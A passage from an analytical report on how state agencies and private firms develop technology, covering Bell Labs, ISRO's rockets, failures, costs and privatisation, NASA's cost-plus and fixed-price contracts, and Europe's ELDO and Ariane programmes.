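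However, Ericsson paid most of the cost, and the Swedish market was too small to recoup it. The company knew by 1969 that it had to replace the AKE, and it might have found another partner. Partnership with the government did not guarantee success either. Ericsson and Televerket had been developing electronics together since 1956, and the historians John Meurling and Richard Jeans, quoted in Ericsson's *Joint development in electronics*, say that "the results were minimal".

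Without Televerket, Ericsson would probably still have produced a new exchange eventually, but it would have had fewer engineers and been strongly tempted to keep improving the AKE. A three-year delay would have brought the AXE to market at the same time as System X. There is better evidence that Televerket's people and judgement were important than that its orders were.

### Bell Labs and the question of ownership

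All these laboratories are usually compared with Bell Labs, which was private. AT&T and its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, jointly owned Bell Labs, and AT&T also owned most of America's local telephone companies. Those companies funded research from their revenue, and regulators let them recover the cost from subscribers. Bell Labs therefore had a guaranteed buyer and income as steady as any ministry could offer. It invented the transistor in 1947 and designed the first large computer-controlled exchange, which opened in New Jersey in 1965.

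Foreign competitors gained from this too. NEC obtained a sample transistor from Bell Labs in 1950. Bell Labs invited Inose to consult because of his work on simulating telephone traffic, and Kawashima traces Inose's contribution to digital switching to that stay.

Exports, though, do not measure how competitive Bell's equipment was. Kawashima explains that when NTT wanted to import an American exchange in 1952, it had to buy from a smaller manufacturer because antitrust restrictions prevented Western Electric from exporting. In the United States, AT&T's companies were Western Electric's captive customers until the courts broke up the group in 1984. A statement to the Senate Finance Committee predicted that the break-up would open the American market to billions of dollars of foreign equipment, which suggests that some in the industry doubted whether Western Electric would keep those customers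 in open competition.

Bell Labs shows that long-term research does not require a state-owned laboratory. Secure funding seems to matter more than ownership, since CNET and Bell Labs both had it and both developed important technology early. But the Post Office could also offer secure funding, and System X still had few buyers abroad. Bell's money came from subscribers who had no choice of telephone company, under an arrangement that public regulators approved, so it was not really private in the ordinary sense.

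## Learning by repeated launches: the Indian Space Research Organisation

ISRO has learned largely by launching, even though a rocket that fails is lost, usually along with a satellite that took years to build. Engineers working on a new telephone exchange, by contrast, can try it out in one town and repair its faults while it runs. ISRO has made about a hundred attempts to reach orbit since 1979, and the capacity of its rockets has grown from 40 kg to several tonnes. The Indian government, like the state telephone monopolies, was a dependable customer. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Management of Launch Services* (2016) counts 31 operational flights of ISRO's main rocket up to March 2016, 25 of them for the government.

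### Scientists in charge

India's space work began in 1962 under a national committee, and ISRO followed in August 1969. In June 1972 the government created a Space Commission to set policy and a Department of Space to carry it out. The department took over ISRO that September, according to the Department of Space's *Annual Report 2025-26*. The department's secretary reports directly to the prime minister and chairs both the Space Commission and ISRO.

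A scientist or engineer has always held this post. Three people, Satish Dhawan, U. R. Rao and K. Kasturirangan, held it from 1972 to 2003. Six have held it since, so tenures have been shorter on average than in the period when ISRO developed its first rockets.

ISRO passes Gopal and Manjunath's test more clearly than C-DOT does, because its experts' authority belonged to a permanent department and survived many changes of government. The drawback is that the same person proposes space projects, chairs the commission that approves them and chairs the agency that carries them out. These features alone cannot explain ISRO's success, since India's nuclear programme has a very similar structure and has never exported a reactor.

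ISRO's leaders and ministers also tolerated early failures. On 10 August 1979 the first SLV-3 fell into the Bay of Bengal about five minutes after launch. Abdul Kalam, who led the project and later became India's president, often told how Dhawan faced the press that day and took responsibility. When the second SLV-3 reached orbit in July 1980, Dhawan let Kalam announce it.

Kalam admired Dhawan, but the government's conduct supports the story. ISRO's next rocket, the ASLV, failed in 1987 and again in 1988, and in 1992 it left a satellite in too low an orbit. The government kept funding the ASLV and the much larger PSLV, though it did not show C-DOT's founders the same patience.

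### From the SLV-3 to the LVM3

The table gives each rocket's record up to early December 2026. A low orbit is a few hundred kilometres up. A transfer orbit is the long ellipse from which a communications satellite climbs to geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km above the equator, where it stays over the same point on Earth.

| Rocket | First attempt | First full success | Payload | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
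| SLV-3 | August 1979 | July 1980 | 40 kg to low orbit | 4 launches: 1 failure, 1 orbit too low |
| ASLV | March 1987 | May 1994 | 150 kg to low orbit | 4 launches: 2 failures, 1 orbit too low |
| PSLV | September 1993 | October 1994 | Up to 1,700 kg to polar orbit | 64 launches, 4 failures |
| GSLV | April 2001 | May 2003 | About 2,000 kg to transfer orbit | 20 launches, 4 failures |
| LVM3 | June 2017, after a 2014 test below orbit | June 2017 | About 4,000 kg to transfer orbit | 8 launches, no failures |
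| SSLV | August 2022 | February 2023 | 500 kg to low orbit | 3 launches, 1 failure |

Most of these rockets reused parts of earlier ones, so ISRO seldom had to prove every part of a rocket at once. The ASLV was essentially an SLV-3 with two extra boosters and better guidance. The PSLV added a much larger solid-fuel motor and a liquid-fuel engine, the Vikas. ISRO based the Vikas on a design it had obtained in the 1970s by lending engineers to the French company developing it. The GSLV kept the large motor and the Vikas and put a new kind of engine on top.

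The PSLV's first flight failed because of a software error in its steering, and the second succeeded thirteen months later. The auditor counts all of the next 32 flights, up to March 2016, as successes, although one in 1997 left its satellite in a lower orbit than planned. The SSLV, a small rocket for small satellites, reached orbit six months after its first failure. In both cases ISRO understood the fault and had another rocket nearly ready, but the GSLV had neither advantage.

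### The cryogenic engine

A cryogenic engine burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen, which gives more thrust per kilogram of fuel than the propellants in the PSLV. A rocket with a cryogenic upper stage can therefore carry a heavier satellite to a high orbit. But liquid hydrogen boils at −253°C. The pumps must spin very fast at that temperature, close to a chamber at thousands of degrees, and the engine must ignite in a vacuum. The United States first flew such an engine successfully in 1963, and China in 1984.

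In January 1991 ISRO signed a contract with the Soviet agency Glavkosmos to buy two cryogenic engines and the technology to make more. The United States objected that this would break the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among supplier countries to limit the spread of missiles, and imposed sanctions on both organisations in May 1992. Indian officials replied that cryogenic engines are poorly suited to missiles because crews have to fuel them just before launch. Russia gave in to the American pressure in July 1993. It eventually sold India seven finished engines but did not transfer the technology.

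ISRO began its own engine project in 1994 and used the Russian engines in the meantime. The first GSLV flew in April 2001. On 15 April 2010 ISRO launched the first GSLV with an Indian cryogenic engine. The engine ignited, but the pump feeding it liquid hydrogen stopped after about a second, and the rocket fell into the sea. That December another GSLV, with a Russian engine, broke up less than a minute after lift-off.

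ISRO redesigned the pump and tested the engine again on the ground. It called off a launch in August 2013 because fuel was leaking from a lower stage. On 5 January 2014 the Indian engine finally worked and put the 1,982 kg satellite GSAT-14 into orbit.

The Indian engine's first success came 23 years after the GSLV programme began and 20 years after ISRO started its own engine project. The government had approved sixteen operational GSLVs, ten of them for launch between 2005 and 2011, and expected twelve of the sixteen to use the Indian engine, although it had never flown. The first satellite delayed by the lack of an engine was GSAT-6, due for launch in June 2008. The engine first succeeded five and a half years after that date, and GSAT-6 flew in August 2015, more than seven years late.

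The American embargo explains part of this. ISRO had to work out for itself what Glavkosmos had agreed to teach, and export controls made some materials and components hard to obtain. But the gap of almost four years between the 2010 failure and the 2014 success came long after the Russian deal collapsed. ISRO launched only nine GSLVs between 2001 and 2015, so its engineers had few chances to learn from flight.

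Later results suggest that ISRO did learn. The LVM3's Indian cryogenic engine is larger and simpler than the GSLV's, and it worked on its first flight in June 2017. The older GSLV engine has been less reliable. Hindustan Times' *Isro returns to the launch pad* (2026) attributes the loss of the satellite EOS-03 in August 2021 to a leaking valve in the GSLV's cryogenic stage.

### Rockets without satellites, and satellites without rockets

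The Comptroller and Auditor General found that the department had planned 33 PSLV launches between 2007 and 2016 and carried out 24. Lack of money was not the cause, since the department returned 115 billion rupees of its budget unspent in those nine years, roughly $2.2 billion at the exchange rates of the time.

The usual problem was a late satellite. Of the 20 government satellites that the auditors examined, 18 missed their launch dates, by between 13 months and about eight years. The astronomy satellite Astrosat, planned for 2005–06, flew in September 2015. The department answered that nobody can develop satellites and rockets in step, because every satellite is a new design while rockets are built in series. That is a fair account of the difficulty, but it also means that ISRO's opportunities to practise launching depended on how quickly its other laboratories finished their satellites.

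GSAT-6 waited years for a rocket, partly because the department thought launching such a small communications satellite abroad was uneconomic. ISRO's sales company, Antrix, had agreed in 2005 to lease most of the satellite's capacity to a private firm, Devas, but the government cancelled the contract in 2011. After its launch in 2015, the satellite sat idle for much of its intended life because the ground equipment its users needed was not ready. A launch record does not show whether a working satellite in orbit provides any service.

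### Foreign customers and full costs

ISRO has launched more than 430 foreign satellites, 101 of them on a single PSLV in February 2017. This count overstates the size of its commercial launch business, because most of the satellites were tiny and shared a rocket with an Indian one. According to the auditor, commercial customers owned 57 of the 92 satellites (62 per cent) that operational PSLVs had carried by March 2016, but those satellites made up only 15 per cent of the weight.

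Some of these buyers had a choice. The European Space Agency, whose member states have their own rockets, bought a PSLV launch for its Proba-3 satellites in December 2024. The satellite internet company OneWeb is a less clear case, because it bought two LVM3 launches after losing its Russian ones over the invasion of Ukraine, and an Indian group was among its main owners. But American policy long discouraged US satellite companies from using Indian rockets, on the grounds that a state agency could undercut private firms.

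The auditors' findings suggest that this fear had some basis. Antrix sold six dedicated PSLV launches between 2007 and 2015 for a total of 7.08 billion rupees, and none of the six contracts covered ISRO's costs. The Comptroller and Auditor General calculated that the full price, including a profit, would have been 3.64 billion rupees (about $70 million) higher, so customers paid about two thirds of the full price.

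ISRO had not noticed the loss because its figure for the cost of a rocket included materials and manufacture but left out salaries, administration, facility upkeep, the launch itself and tracking. To estimate the omitted labour, the auditors used an internal study that put the work on one PSLV at 74,000 person-days, equal to 154 people for two years. Their estimate was cautious, since the department's own figure was 273 people.

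Weak oversight made it easier for Antrix to agree to low prices. In 2008 it promised two launches to the European company Astrium without asking the Space Commission. When the department's finance member objected to the first launch in 2011, Antrix replied that cancelling would lead to damages and the loss of a valuable customer. The commission approved the launch after the fact. For the second launch, officials pushed the price up from €14.7 million to €17.1 million, which was still below cost.

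The department defended the first contract as a way to win the confidence of foreign buyers. This has some support, since the shortfall fell from 793 million rupees on the first dedicated launch to 354 million on the sixth. The department also argued that small satellites carried in spare space earned extra income on a flight that would have taken place anyway. That justifies carrying the small satellites, but not selling a dedicated launch at a loss.

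The auditors put the full price of the smallest PSLV in 2015–16 at 1.87 million rupees (about $28,500) per kilogram of payload. This was roughly ten times the list price per kilogram of a fully loaded Falcon 9, SpaceX's main rocket. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the PSLV was flying to polar orbits, which reduce the weight a rocket can carry, and few customers fill a Falcon 9. The owner of a small satellite may also accept a higher price for a flight to exactly the right orbit. Even so, ISRO was not a cheap way to send heavy loads to space.

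ISRO's reputation for low cost comes more from its scientific missions. Its Mars orbiter, launched in 2013, cost about $74 million, a ninth of the price of NASA's MAVEN, which reached Mars in the same week. But MAVEN carried about four times the weight of instruments, and Indian engineers earned a fraction of American salaries. Low wages are an advantage for India, but they would also lower a private Indian company's costs, so they are not evidence that ISRO is unusually efficient.

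India has also continued to buy launches from abroad. Between 2000 and 2015, Europe's Ariane 5 carried 12 of the 18 operational communications and weather satellites that India sent to geostationary orbit. The launch contracts cost 43.7 billion rupees, more than five times what Antrix earned from the PSLV contracts that the auditors examined. In November 2024, India sent the 4,700 kg GSAT-N2 to Florida for launch because the satellite was too heavy for the LVM3.

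India's share of the commercial launch market is small on any reasonable count, though estimates vary with what they include, especially how they treat SpaceX's launches of its own satellites. ISRO made five of the more than 300 orbital launches worldwide in 2025. According to the Department of Space, the order book for dedicated foreign launches in late 2025 consisted of two PSLVs, one LVM3 and one SSLV.

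### The PSLV failures of 2025 and 2026

The PSLV was ISRO's most dependable rocket until 18 May 2025, when its third stage failed and the radar satellite EOS-09 was lost. The third stage is a solid-fuel motor that fires once the rocket has left most of the atmosphere. A national committee investigated, ISRO modified the motor, and the new version performed as expected in two ground tests in October and November. On 12 January 2026 the next PSLV also failed, shortly before the third stage was due to separate, and a satellite built by the defence ministry's research agency was lost.

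The second failure is more worrying because it suggests that ISRO had either misunderstood the first or fixed only part of the problem. Ground tests cannot reproduce every condition of flight. Outsiders have had little to judge by, since the department's annual report, far less candid than Dhawan's press conference, describes an "anomaly" in the third stage without giving its cause.

More frequent flights might have helped. ISRO has launched 64 PSLVs in 33 years, about two a year. At that pace, a change in a supplier or a manufacturing process can go unnoticed for a long time, and experienced staff may retire between one fault and the next. This is a plausible explanation for what went wrong, but nothing ISRO has published confirms it.

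ISRO launched nothing for nearly eight months after the January failure. Lele (2026), in *ISRO's comeback with the successful launch of EOS-05*, argues that ISRO did not need to ground every rocket, because the PSLV's faults were not directly relevant to the GSLV. By Lele's count, India had made one launch by July, which failed. SpaceX made its hundredth launch of the year in mid-August, China had made 60 by late August, and Russia had managed ten while at war. Lele accepts that launch counts are an incomplete measure of a space programme, but considers them a good sign of how well a country can manufacture and operate rockets.

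The GSLV then succeeded on 4 September with EOS-05, which ISRO had planned to launch by March, and again at the end of October with a navigation satellite. By early December, ISRO had attempted three launches in 2026, and two had succeeded. It had aimed for 17 launches in the financial year ending in March 2027, including test flights for its crewed programme, and was certain to fall far short.

On 12 November ISRO test-fired another strengthened third stage, with changes to the nozzle, seals and inspection procedure, according to Jspace News' *ISRO completes static test of strengthened PSLV third stage* (2026). Business Standard's *Isro eyes early-2027 launch of PSLV rocket after two successive failures* (2026) cites unnamed people familiar with the plans who expect the PSLV to return to flight in January 2027, though ISRO had not settled the date.

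### Handing production to industry

India began to reorganise its space programme before these failures. In March 2019 the government founded NewSpace India Limited (NSIL), a state-owned company that sells launches and satellite services and commissions rockets from manufacturers. Reforms in June 2020 opened the field to private companies and led to a new agency, IN-SPACe, which authorises and promotes their work. Under a 2023 policy, industry is to build established rockets, with NSIL organising the work.

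NSIL has ordered five PSLVs from a consortium of Hindustan Aeronautics Limited (HAL) and the private engineering company Larsen & Toubro. Free Press Journal's *India's Space Sector Eyes Historic Milestone With First Fully Industry-Built PSLV Launch* (2026) values the contract at 8.6 billion rupees. That is 1.72 billion per rocket, or about a million rupees per kilogram of payload, excluding launch costs. In September 2025 ISRO also agreed to transfer the SSLV design to HAL.

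NSIL tries to prevent another GSAT-6 by building satellites only when customers ask for them. In 2024–25 it made a profit of 8.2 billion rupees on revenue of 27.6 billion (about $325 million). Those figures include leasing capacity on 15 communications satellites, so they do not show whether its launches now cover their costs.

The dispute over these changes became public in August 2026, when Pawan Goenka, the chairman of IN-SPACe, said that ISRO would eventually stop making rockets. He reasoned that ISRO could then concentrate on research, new technology and scientific missions (Outlook India, *ISRO To Shift Launch Vehicle Production To Private Sector, Focus On Research*, 2026).

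The reformers' best argument is that India needs more launches than ISRO has managed. ISRO's chairman, V. Narayanan, says in The Pioneer's *Will address concerns of employees, says ISRO chief Narayanan on privatisation concerns* (2026) that the country needs about 50 a year. ISRO has never made more than seven in a calendar year. Companies could raise money and build factories to make up the difference, and they may gain a new domestic customer. Business Standard reports that the businessman Mukesh Ambani wants to launch 1,600 satellites to compete with SpaceX's internet service. Regular orders on that scale would give Indian manufacturers the kind of practice that Korea Telecom's orders gave the makers of the TDX exchange.

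On 4 September nine associations of ISRO employees wrote to Narayanan to ask whether the government had approved a withdrawal from rocket-making, and if so when and on what authority (Jagannathan, 2026, *Why ISRO Staff Are Worried About ISRO's Future*). They feared that ISRO would have less work of its own, recruit fewer people and offer poorer careers. They also argued that technology developed with public money is a national asset, and that any transfer must be open and protect safety and strategic needs.

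Their complaint that private firms are benefiting at the expense of the public sector is weaker than the rest, because so far much of the production is moving from a government department to a state-owned enterprise. The Indian government holds a controlling share in HAL, which leads the PSLV consortium and will receive the SSLV design.

ISRO replied two days later that it would not be privatised and that its importance would not diminish. According to its statement, reported in The Pioneer's *ISRO says it will not be privatised* (2026), ISRO will keep advanced research, human spaceflight, new rockets and planetary missions, and leave mature rockets and routine satellites to private or state-owned companies chosen by competition. ISRO thus confirmed the associations' main suspicion about manufacturing but rejected their description of it.

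Narayanan pointed out that the change is smaller than it sounds. About 80 per cent of the budget for a PSLV or GSLV launch already goes to Indian industry, and some 450 Indian companies supply ISRO, according to The Pioneer's *ISRO chief reassures staff over privatisation concerns* (2026). ISRO is mainly giving up the assembly of the rocket and the responsibility for making all the parts work together. Those tasks are a modest share of the cost, but engineers learn how a design behaves in practice by doing them.

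Former employees share the concern. In October ISRO's pensioners held a seminar on the agency's future in Thiruvananthapuram, where the main speaker was former chairman G. Madhavan Nair. Aravind (2026), in *ISRO built India’s space programme. Can it survive its space reforms?*, quotes the pensioners' secretary, Johnson Fernandez, who feared that the ISRO they took pride in was "getting destroyed". Retired staff have no jobs to protect, so their worry is harder to dismiss, but they may be attached to the organisation as they knew it.

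The two sides also disagree about departures. Narayanan said that about 150 people a year had resigned over the previous five or six years, from a staff of 20,000 that includes more than 8,000 scientists. Even if all of them were scientists, fewer than 2 per cent of the scientists would have resigned each year, a far lower rate than C-DOT's in the early 2000s. But Aravind reports an estimate of at least 100 resignations from critical missions within a few months, and in July 2026 the department restricted the right of scientists on such missions to leave. Even a low average rate could be damaging if the people leaving are those who understand a particular engine. They can now work for the private space companies that the reforms encouraged.

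The PSLV failures do little to support either side. Both rockets flew under ISRO's control, so private production did not cause the failures, but nor do the failures show that a company would have built a better third stage. The first PSLV from HAL and Larsen & Toubro, which NSIL had expected to launch in early 2026, must wait until ISRO's own version has flown successfully. Both companies have made parts for ISRO for decades, but ISRO's engineers designed the rocket. If no one else can correct its faults, the consortium will be much like the manufacturers that made C-DOT's exchanges but could not improve them.

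## Building in-house or buying: NASA, SpaceX and Ariane

India has only just begun to order finished rockets from industry. NASA has paid companies to design their own rockets since 2006, but it still directs the design of its largest one. Private firms do most of the manufacturing under both approaches, as they did for Apollo. The two approaches differ in who controls the design, who owns the finished rocket and who pays for cost overruns.

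### Who pays for an overrun

A cost-plus contract repays the supplier's costs and adds a fee, while a fixed-price contract pays an agreed sum whatever the work costs. Suppose a company expects to spend $1 billion developing a rocket and earn $80 million, but the work costs $1.5 billion.

| | Government pays | Supplier's result |
|---|---|---|
| Either contract, work costs $1 billion | $1.08 billion | $80 million profit |
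| Cost-plus, work costs $1.5 billion | $1.58 billion | $80 million profit |
| Fixed-price, work costs $1.5 billion | $1.08 billion | $420 million loss |

The cost-plus supplier loses nothing from the overrun, and its engineers stay in work for longer. The fixed-price supplier has a strong reason to avoid the loss, but it can save money by testing less, or threaten to stop unless the government pays more. Cautious bidders ask for a higher price at the start to protect themselves. If this company had asked for $1.3 billion, the government would have paid an extra $220 million even if nothing had gone wrong. Under either contract, the government will usually pay for the changes if it alters its requirements halfway through.

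Agencies try to correct the weakness of cost-plus contracts by making part of the fee depend on performance. This works only if that part is large enough to matter and the agency grades the work strictly. Bechtel's contract to build a launch tower for NASA was originally worth $383 million, of which $23 million depended on NASA's judgement of the work. The contract had grown to almost $1.6 billion by February 2026, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Management of Programs and Projects after Mission Termination* (2026). The office had questioned nearly $6 million in performance fees that NASA paid Bechtel despite the company's poor work.

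### The cargo programme and the cost of Falcon 9

NASA started its commercial cargo programme in 2006 because the Space Shuttle was due to retire and the International Space Station would still need supplies. It told companies how much cargo to deliver and left the design to them. The companies kept ownership of their rockets and had to invest their own money. NASA paid a fixed amount each time a company passed an agreed milestone, such as a design review or a test flight.

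NASA paid only for finished steps, so it could easily stop paying a company. In 2007 it ended its agreement with Rocketplane Kistler, one of the first two companies, because the company had failed to raise enough private money, and brought in Orbital Sciences instead. SpaceX was still working on the same task. Qian and Xu's argument that state bodies struggle to stop projects therefore does not fit this case.

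Zapata's *An Assessment of Cost Improvements in the NASA COTS/CRS Program* puts NASA's development payments to SpaceX at $396 million and the company's own investment at $454 million. Together these paid for the Falcon 9 rocket and the Dragon cargo capsule, which first reached the International Space Station in May 2012, more than two years late. NASA's spending on the whole development programme grew from a planned $500 million to about $800 million.

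NASA first estimated that Falcon 9 would have cost $3.98 billion under the agency's traditional approach. SpaceX had spent $390 million, a figure that NASA verified and that included $90 million for a smaller predecessor, Falcon 1. The common claim that SpaceX was ten times cheaper comes from this comparison.

NASA's own revision contradicts the claim. After visiting SpaceX, NASA's analysts found that they had counted the weight of some structures as electronics and had underestimated how much hardware came from Falcon 1 or from ordinary suppliers. NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) gives corrected estimates of $1.38 billion under a cost-plus contract and $443 million under a fixed-price one. The cost-plus estimate is about three and a half times what SpaceX spent.

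Even the revised gap exists partly because the cost-plus estimate includes the supplier's fee, programme support and a reserve for problems, while the fixed-price estimate leaves them out. Without these items, the cost-plus estimate falls to about $900 million, roughly double the fixed-price one. Most of the remaining difference comes from the analysts' assumptions that a fixed-price project would have stable requirements, an efficient team, few managers and no government oversight. Because the model assumes these conditions, it cannot show that a fixed-price contract produces them. SpaceX's actual spending is better evidence, and it suggests that NASA saved a great deal, though probably not nine tenths of the cost.

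SpaceX attributed its low costs to its small workforce and to building much of its rockets in-house. It told NASA that each dollar of work it sent to a subcontractor would cost it $3 to $5, because of the subcontractor's overheads and profit. Making its own engines and structures also let it change the whole rocket without negotiating with other firms.

The savings continued once the cargo flights began. Zapata, who analysed costs for NASA, calculates that delivering a kilogram to the station cost $89,000 with SpaceX and $135,000 with Orbital, compared with $272,000 for a Shuttle flying twice a year. That last figure depends heavily on how often the Shuttle flew, because NASA had to pay the workforce all year. At five flights a year, the cost would have fallen to $96,000, less than Orbital's. The Shuttle could also carry a crew. Much of NASA's saving came from buying a small amount of transport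 instead of maintaining a fleet.

Falcon 9 also sold well to customers who could have gone elsewhere. In 2016 SpaceX won the American military's first competitive fixed-price launch contract in over a decade, according to ICEAA (2025). Commercial satellite operators bought many more flights. SpaceX first landed a Falcon 9 booster in December 2015 and reused one in 2017. It launched 165 Falcon 9s in 2025, although most carried satellites for its own internet service.

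### The Space Launch System

NASA uses its older approach to develop the Space Launch System (SLS), the rocket that sends astronauts towards the Moon. The agency owns the rocket, sets its detailed requirements and pays Boeing and other firms mainly through cost-plus contracts. Congress made some of the most important design decisions. A 2010 law specified how much the rocket should lift and required NASA to use existing contracts, workers and Shuttle technology where practicable. The Shuttle reused its main engines, but each SLS launch discards four of them, and new ones cost about $100 million each, although using old parts had seemed likely to save money.

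Development of the SLS began in November 2011 with a target date of 2016, according to Digital Journal, and the rocket first flew in November 2022. NASA Office of Inspector General (2023) puts the delay at nearly four years because it counts from a later official target. *NASA Inspector General Highly Critical of SLS Spending*, published by Payload, covers an audit that found overruns of $6 billion on the engine and booster contracts alone and attributed them to both the cost-plus terms and the use of old designs.

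In testimony to Congress, Scott, of the inspector general's office, estimated that each of the first four SLS launches would cost at least $4.2 billion, excluding $42 billion already spent on development. Fortune (2026) puts the rocket's cost at about $4 billion, four times early estimates. That is too high for the SLS alone, since Scott's figure also covers the Orion capsule and the ground equipment. The inspector general had earlier put the rocket's share at $2.2 billion.

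Congress asked for a larger upper stage in 2015. Boeing's contract to build it was worth $962 million, with delivery due in March 2021. By March 2026 the contract's value had reached almost $2 billion with no delivery date, and the NASA Office of Inspector General projected a final cost of $3.7 billion. That projection is based on past trends and is not a full estimate, but NASA had already rated Boeing's work unsatisfactory. NASA's administrator, Isaacman, told the Senate that private rockets could already carry the extra cargo for less.

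Suppliers were not always the main cause of cost growth. Changes ordered by NASA added $203 million to the contract for an adapter planned for above the new stage, while the supplier's own overruns added $62 million. NASA also ordered Bechtel's launch tower before settling the design of the upper stage it was meant to serve. No company could have given a reliable fixed price for that tower, so a different contract would not by itself have solved the problem.

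In February 2026 NASA dropped the upper stage, the adapter and the tower. It will fly a single version of the SLS with a modified Centaur V, an upper stage already in use on another rocket, according to CSIS's *What Comes Next for Artemis?*. New Space Economy reports that Congress rejected a White House proposal to end the SLS after its third flight and instead set aside $1.025 billion a year for it until 2029.

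The SLS does work. It carried four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026, and engineers attached the next rocket's core stage to its boosters on 28 October (Fairley, 2026, *Artemis III SLS Core Stage Joins Boosters at Kennedy*). The next rocket's flight will test Moon landers in Earth orbit in 2027, but NASA has not set a firm date (Wall, 2026, *NASA lays out plan for Artemis 3 moon-lander test flight*). NASA hopes to land astronauts on the Moon in 2028 (CBS News, 2026, *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing*).

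Comparing the SLS with Falcon 9 is somewhat unfair, because Falcon 9 is a much smaller rocket and cannot send a crew to the Moon. SpaceX's Starship is a closer match, but it first reached orbit only in September 2026. Still, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, now accepts much of the criticism. He promised an end to programmes "too big to fail, too costly to succeed" in a speech reproduced in *Comments By NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman On 23 October 2026* (Cowing, 2026). Isaacman has flown on SpaceX's capsule twice and is not a neutral judge, but NASA's auditors had reached similar conclusions years earlier.

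### When fixed prices fail

In 2014 NASA extended the cargo model to astronauts. It was paying Russia as much as $90 million a seat to fly them, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General. NASA awarded Boeing a fixed-price contract for $4.2 billion and SpaceX one for $2.6 billion. SpaceX carried its first crew in 2020 and had completed twelve crewed missions by June 2026. Boeing's capsule, Starliner, has flown one crew. Its thrusters failed as it approached the station in June 2024, and NASA brought the two astronauts home on a SpaceX capsule about nine months later.

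The fixed price protected NASA from most of the bill. *Boeing's Starliner Losses Reach $2 Billion* (2025) reports that Boeing lost about $5 billion in 2024 alone on five fixed-price contracts, including Starliner. But the contract also limited what NASA knew. According to *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026), the agency's investigation concluded that a "limited-touch" approach had left NASA without the knowledge it needed to certify the capsule. SpaceQ also quotes the investigators criticizing Boeing for relying on subcontractors without supervising them properly.

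NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* found that the agency was overconfident because of Boeing's long experience, accepted unrealistic schedules and did not use its right to see data from the flight simulator. SpaceX had the same kind of contract but did better than Boeing, probably in part because it was improving a cargo capsule that had been flying since 2010.

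A fixed price also holds only to the extent that the buyer is willing to let the supplier fail. NASA wants two ways of reaching orbit, so it can't easily drop Boeing. ABC News' *NASA ramps up support to get Boeing's astronaut capsule flying after fiasco* (2026) reports that NASA agreed in September 2026 to spend another $359 million on Starliner upgrades and related work, although the capsule will not carry astronauts before 2028. Boeing still bears most of its losses, but the extra money gives a private company a mild form of Kornai's soft budget constraint.

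NASA's other fixed-price projects have mixed records. In 2021 it gave Northrop Grumman a fixed-price contract for HALO, a living module for a planned station near the Moon. NASA's own analyses found less than a 1 per cent chance of meeting the schedule. In 2024 the agency returned to cost-plus terms, saying that a fixed price was too difficult to manage for a development project, and two years later it stopped the work. NASA also turned to fixed-price contracts for spacesuits after four of its own attempts to develop them had failed, but The Journal of Space Commerce's *NASA OIG* reports that the new schedules were unrealistic from the start. NASA's small robotic Moon deliveries ran at least 14 months late on average and cost $208 million more than planned, according to The Journal of Space Commerce's *Auditors Flag Cost Overruns, Safety Gaps in NASA’s Moon Lander Programs*.

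The Space Review argues that fixed prices suit repeat orders of a known product but can work badly for new products. NASA's contracts for astronaut landers seem to contradict this. New Space Economy reports that SpaceX's contract grew by only 6 per cent and Blue Origin's by less than 1 per cent, though both companies ran late. But both companies have wealthy founders and have invested heavily in the work themselves, so a stable price for NASA does not mean the landers were cheap to develop. Gizmodo describes a journal article that found NASA's commercial partnerships were not necessarily more cost-effective than building spacecraft itself. Falcon 9 may therefore be an unusually good result.

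### Europe: from ELDO to Ariane

Europe's first joint rocket failed largely because governments divided the work among national teams that no single body controlled. The European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO), founded in the early 1960s, gave the first stage of its Europa rocket to Britain, the second to France and the third to Germany. Italy built the test satellites, Belgium and the Netherlands supplied ground equipment, and Australia provided the first launch site. Each government placed contracts with its own firms, and ELDO's small staff had little power to instruct them.

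The British stage, which had begun as a missile, generally performed well. But all four attempts to reach orbit between 1968 and 1971 failed because of faults in the upper stages, the nose cover and the guidance system. Korea's telephone exchange also had several manufacturers, but ETRI was responsible for making their parts work together, while nobody at ELDO had comparable authority.

In 1973 European ministers agreed to build another rocket, Ariane, largely on French terms. France paid about 60 per cent of the cost, promised to cover large overruns and put its space agency, CNES, in charge of development. Other countries still made parts, but CNES could now decide whether they were good enough. France had also launched satellites on its own rocket since 1965, so its engineers knew how a complete rocket worked. Ariane reached orbit on its first flight in December 1979. Arianespace, a company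 owned by CNES, the manufacturers and several banks, began selling launches the next year.

Few products of government research bodies have sold as well in a competitive market as Ariane 4. It flew 116 times between 1988 and 2003, failed three times and won about half of the world market for commercial satellite launches.

American policy helped Ariane. The United States had planned to move nearly all satellites to the Shuttle and had let production of its older rockets run down. After the Shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, Washington stopped using the Shuttle for commercial satellites, which left customers with few alternatives to Ariane. European governments had also paid for Ariane's development. In 1984 an American firm, Transpace Carriers, complained that Arianespace charged foreign customers less than it charged European governments. President Reagan decided the following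 year that American practices were too similar for the United States to object.

The European Space Agency (ESA), ELDO's successor, divides contracts under a rule called geographic return. A country that pays a tenth of a programme's cost can expect its firms to receive about a tenth of the contracts. The rule gives parliaments a reason to contribute, and without it Ariane might never have had enough money. But it also makes it hard to replace a poor supplier with a better one in another country, and it spreads production over more factories than a private company would choose.

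Geographic return cannot fully explain why Ariane 6, Ariane 5's successor, has struggled to compete, because Ariane 4 succeeded under the same rule. Ariane 4's main rivals were government-backed rockets that also flew only once. In December 2014, a year before SpaceX first landed a booster, ministers approved Ariane 6 as another single-use rocket. Alain Charmeau, then head of its manufacturer, ArianeGroup, defended that choice in 2018. He said that with about ten launches a year, a reusable Ariane would need only one new rocket annually, leaving the factories idle. This is a reasonable commercial argument for a small market, but it also shows how having to provide work in many places can make efficiency a disadvantage for a programme.

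Ariane 6 first flew in July 2024, four years late. It was originally meant to cost half as much as Ariane 5. Commonly quoted prices are about €75 million for the smaller version and €115 million for the larger. Falcon 9, which can lift more than the smaller Ariane 6, lists at about $70 million. European governments have also agreed to pay up to €340 million a year to support Ariane 6's operation, or almost €38 million per launch at nine launches a year.

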